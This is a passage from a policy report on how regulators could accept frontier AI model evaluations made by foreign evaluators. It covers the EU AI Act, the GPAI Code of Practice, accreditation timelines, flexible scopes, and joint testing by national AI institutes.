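EU law has a route for foreign assessors, but it doesn't cover tests of frontier models. Article 39 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 39*, as amended up to 27 July 2026) deals with notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to check products against EU law. An organisation from outside the EU may do this work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the organisation either meets the same requirements as a European body or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The provision has applied since August 2025.

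An American evaluator with a perfect accreditation record could not act as a notified body until the EU and the United States had an agreement that covered the work, even if its accreditation body belonged to Global ACI. Under Recital 127 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission should pursue such agreements, but the recital sets no deadline.

Article 39 belongs to the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. General-purpose models have their own chapter, which has also applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests by independent external evaluators, who need expertise in the risk concerned,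 skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information.

The code does not require accreditation, or an agreement between the EU and the evaluator's country. A British or American evaluator can therefore test a model for European purposes now, without any of the four steps in the table. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the Commission can question the choice later. Under the Act, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

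Developers can skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to another that already complies with the code, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. Accreditation could be useful in the second case, even though the code does not ask for it, because a developer would find it hard to claim that no qualified evaluator existed if five were accredited for the test in question. The Commission would need to keep accreditation from becoming a requirement by habit, which would shut out capable evaluators that had not yet applied.

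### How long an earlier agreement took

The EU and the United States signed an agreement in May 1998 to accept each other's product tests and inspections. It came into force that December and covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, medicines and several other areas. Each area had its own annex, with a transitional period for the two sides to gain confidence in each other's assessors.

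The period for telecommunications was 24 months, so routine acceptance could begin about 31 months after signature. The annex on drug factory inspections allowed three years, but American and European regulators did not finish assessing each other's inspectorates by then. They negotiated a new annex in early 2017, and that November, more than 19 years after the original signature, the US Food and Drug Administration began to rely on inspections by eight European countries. The agency added the remaining EU countries by July 2019.

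Government agencies do drug inspections, so the comparison with private evaluators is loose. Telecommunications is closer because private laboratories do much of the testing, but they test against detailed technical requirements. Frontier evaluation combines private testers with judgements that are hard to check, as in drug inspection, and governments may care about it more than about either of the other two. An AI agreement could easily take longer than 31 months, but it could also move faster if regulators had worked together before signing.

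### A timeline for an evaluator that applies in January 2027

The table follows an imaginary evaluator under three sets of assumptions.

- **Fast.** An existing member of the arrangement accredits the evaluator in six months. The foreign regulator has already adopted Global ACI's model clause and takes a month to check the first report.
- **New agreement.** Accreditation takes two years. The two governments sign an agreement on the day it is granted, and acceptance then takes 31 months, as the telecommunications timetable allowed.
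- **New accreditation body.** A specialist body with a short cycle opens in January 2027 and accredits the evaluator that July. It applies to APAC after three years and keeps to the target times. The foreign regulator has adopted the model clause.

| | Fast | New agreement | New accreditation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator applies | January 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Evaluator accredited | July 2027 | January 2029 | July 2027 |
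| Recognition under the arrangement | Same day | Same day | February 2031 |
| Regulator accepts first report | August 2027 | August 2031 | March 2031 |
| Months since application | 7 | 55 | 50 |
| New generations of model from one developer | 0 or 1 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Top-of-the-range launches by one developer | 2–4 | 18–28 | 17–25 |

The last two rows assume a new generation every 11 months and four to six top-of-the-range launches a year, in line with the earlier counts. The second column is optimistic in leaving out the time needed to negotiate the agreement, though it may also be too pessimistic, since governments could negotiate while the accreditation body was still assessing the evaluator.

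In the second case, if the evaluator's methods have a half-life of six months, only about 3% of those that assessors examined in January 2029 would still work when the wait ended in August 2031.

However, the evaluator has to go through most of this only once. After the regulator has accepted the evaluator's accreditation, a report on a model released the following week needs no new peer evaluation or agreement. If the accreditation body extends the evaluator's scope to a new elicitation technique, the arrangement covers the extension from the same day, so the main remaining delay is in the accreditation process at home.

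Most of the difference between seven months and 55 comes from the legal step, and some comes from domestic accreditation. Peer evaluation adds nothing for an evaluator whose accreditation body is already a member. A government that wants to use foreign evaluations soon would gain most by adopting a clause like Global ACI's now, before any evaluator has an accreditation to show it. The risk is that the government would be promising to accept work it had never seen, from evaluators accredited by any member. It could limit the promise to accreditation bodies that use qualified AI assessors and share their peer evaluation reports.

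### Whether other countries would trust a flexible scope

In principle, a result obtained under a flexible scope counts abroad like any other accredited result. ILAC's terms require signatories to accept reports from one another's laboratories on the same basis as reports from their own, with no exception for methods a laboratory has introduced since its last assessment.

Regulators may be more concerned, because national rules on flexible scopes differ. Under UKAS's rules, a British evaluator might automate its search for better instructions and report an accredited result the same week, while an Irish evaluator that did the same would have to wait for an assessment. If an Irish regulator accepts both evaluators' reports, the British one has an advantage because of its accreditation body, not its skill.

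Evaluators could seek accreditation from whichever body gives them the most freedom. Accreditation bodies' rules on working in one another's countries limit this but don't remove the incentive. A stricter common definition of flexible scope would reduce that incentive, but it would also slow down evaluators in the more permissive countries.

A regulator could protect itself with less effort by requiring each report to state when the accreditation body last examined the method. The regulator might then accept an unexamined method for a routine test, but ask for validation records when the result could decide whether a model is released. Listing acceptable techniques by name in the regulation would be a mistake, because an evaluator with a flexible scope at home would in effect have a fixed one abroad.

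### Joint testing by national AI institutes

Governments are also trying to make test results comparable without accreditation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024, links public institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Several of these institutes test frontier models themselves.

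The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, whether its answers went beyond a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, and in how testers optimised the model, could affect the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. The July 2025 exercise on agents focused on problems of method and did not try to rank models.

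Two competent testers can get different scores from the same model, so under either route, a foreign regulator cannot treat scores as interchangeable just because the testers are certified as competent. Agreement on details such as the number of attempts, the computation allowed and how answers are marked would help more than certification.

The network's first guidance on good practice, published in July 2026, covers these details. AISI expects agreement among the institutes to make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance appeared about 20 months after the network's first meeting, much less time than it usually takes to revise an accreditation standard. The members plan to agree next on practices for other common problems, particularly in testing agents.

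Regulators cannot tell from shared practice which evaluators follow it. The joint exercises are a poor substitute for proficiency tests because nobody knows the right answer for a frontier model. The participants are also public institutes, not the private evaluators whose reports regulators would receive. The network could give private evaluators a model with a hidden ability that the network already knows about, and share the results with all its members. A regulator in Canada would then have direct evidence about an evaluator in Korea, even if neither country had an agreement.

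Security concerns limit how much the institutes and evaluators can share. The Canadian institute has argued publicly for as much transparency as possible, but it would still withhold sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and ways around safeguards. A foreign regulator may therefore receive a biosecurity report without the test tasks it is based on. The regulator then relies heavily on someone who has seen those tasks, such as an accreditation body or a partner institute.

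Legal metrology covers measuring instruments such as shop scales. In its international certification system, a test laboratory can show competence through either accreditation or peer assessment, according to OIML, which runs the system. A laboratory that chooses accreditation in the main scheme must use an accreditation body that belongs to the ILAC arrangement or to a regional one that ILAC recognises. AI institutes could offer evaluators the same choice, with the institutes' specialists acting as peer assessors for techniques that accreditation bodies do not yet understand.

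### Accepting results case by case

A regulator can read a foreign evaluator's report on the latest model, question the staff and decide whether to rely on the report, without waiting for a recognition arrangement. The EU's code already leads to something close to this. Reviewing the work directly removes most of the delay in the timeline. It also lets the regulator judge the method the evaluator actually used, whereas an accreditation may rest on a method that assessors saw two years ago.

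Nobody knows in advance whether a regulator abroad will accept an evaluator's report. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in five countries, and each regulator has a 90% chance of accepting a given evaluator's report. If they decide independently, the chance that all five accept it is only 59%. The developer may then pay for a second evaluation in case the first is rejected, or choose a well-known evaluator over a better one. New evaluators would suffer most, because they have no record of earlier acceptances.

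Case-by-case review also takes up experts' time. Anthropic and Google together had about ten top-of-the-range launches in the year counted earlier. If ten regulators each reviewed one report on every launch, they would make 100 decisions a year about ten models. Small countries could not staff that work and would probably copy a larger country's decision without examining the evidence.

Regulators could keep most of the speed and recover some of the predictability by publishing their decisions with reasons. After a regulator had accepted three reports from the same evaluator, it could presume the fourth was acceptable unless the evaluator had changed its key staff or used an unfamiliar technique. Other members of the network could adopt the presumption or explain why they disagreed. An evaluator could start building that record with its first report in 2027, while its accreditation application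 was still under way.
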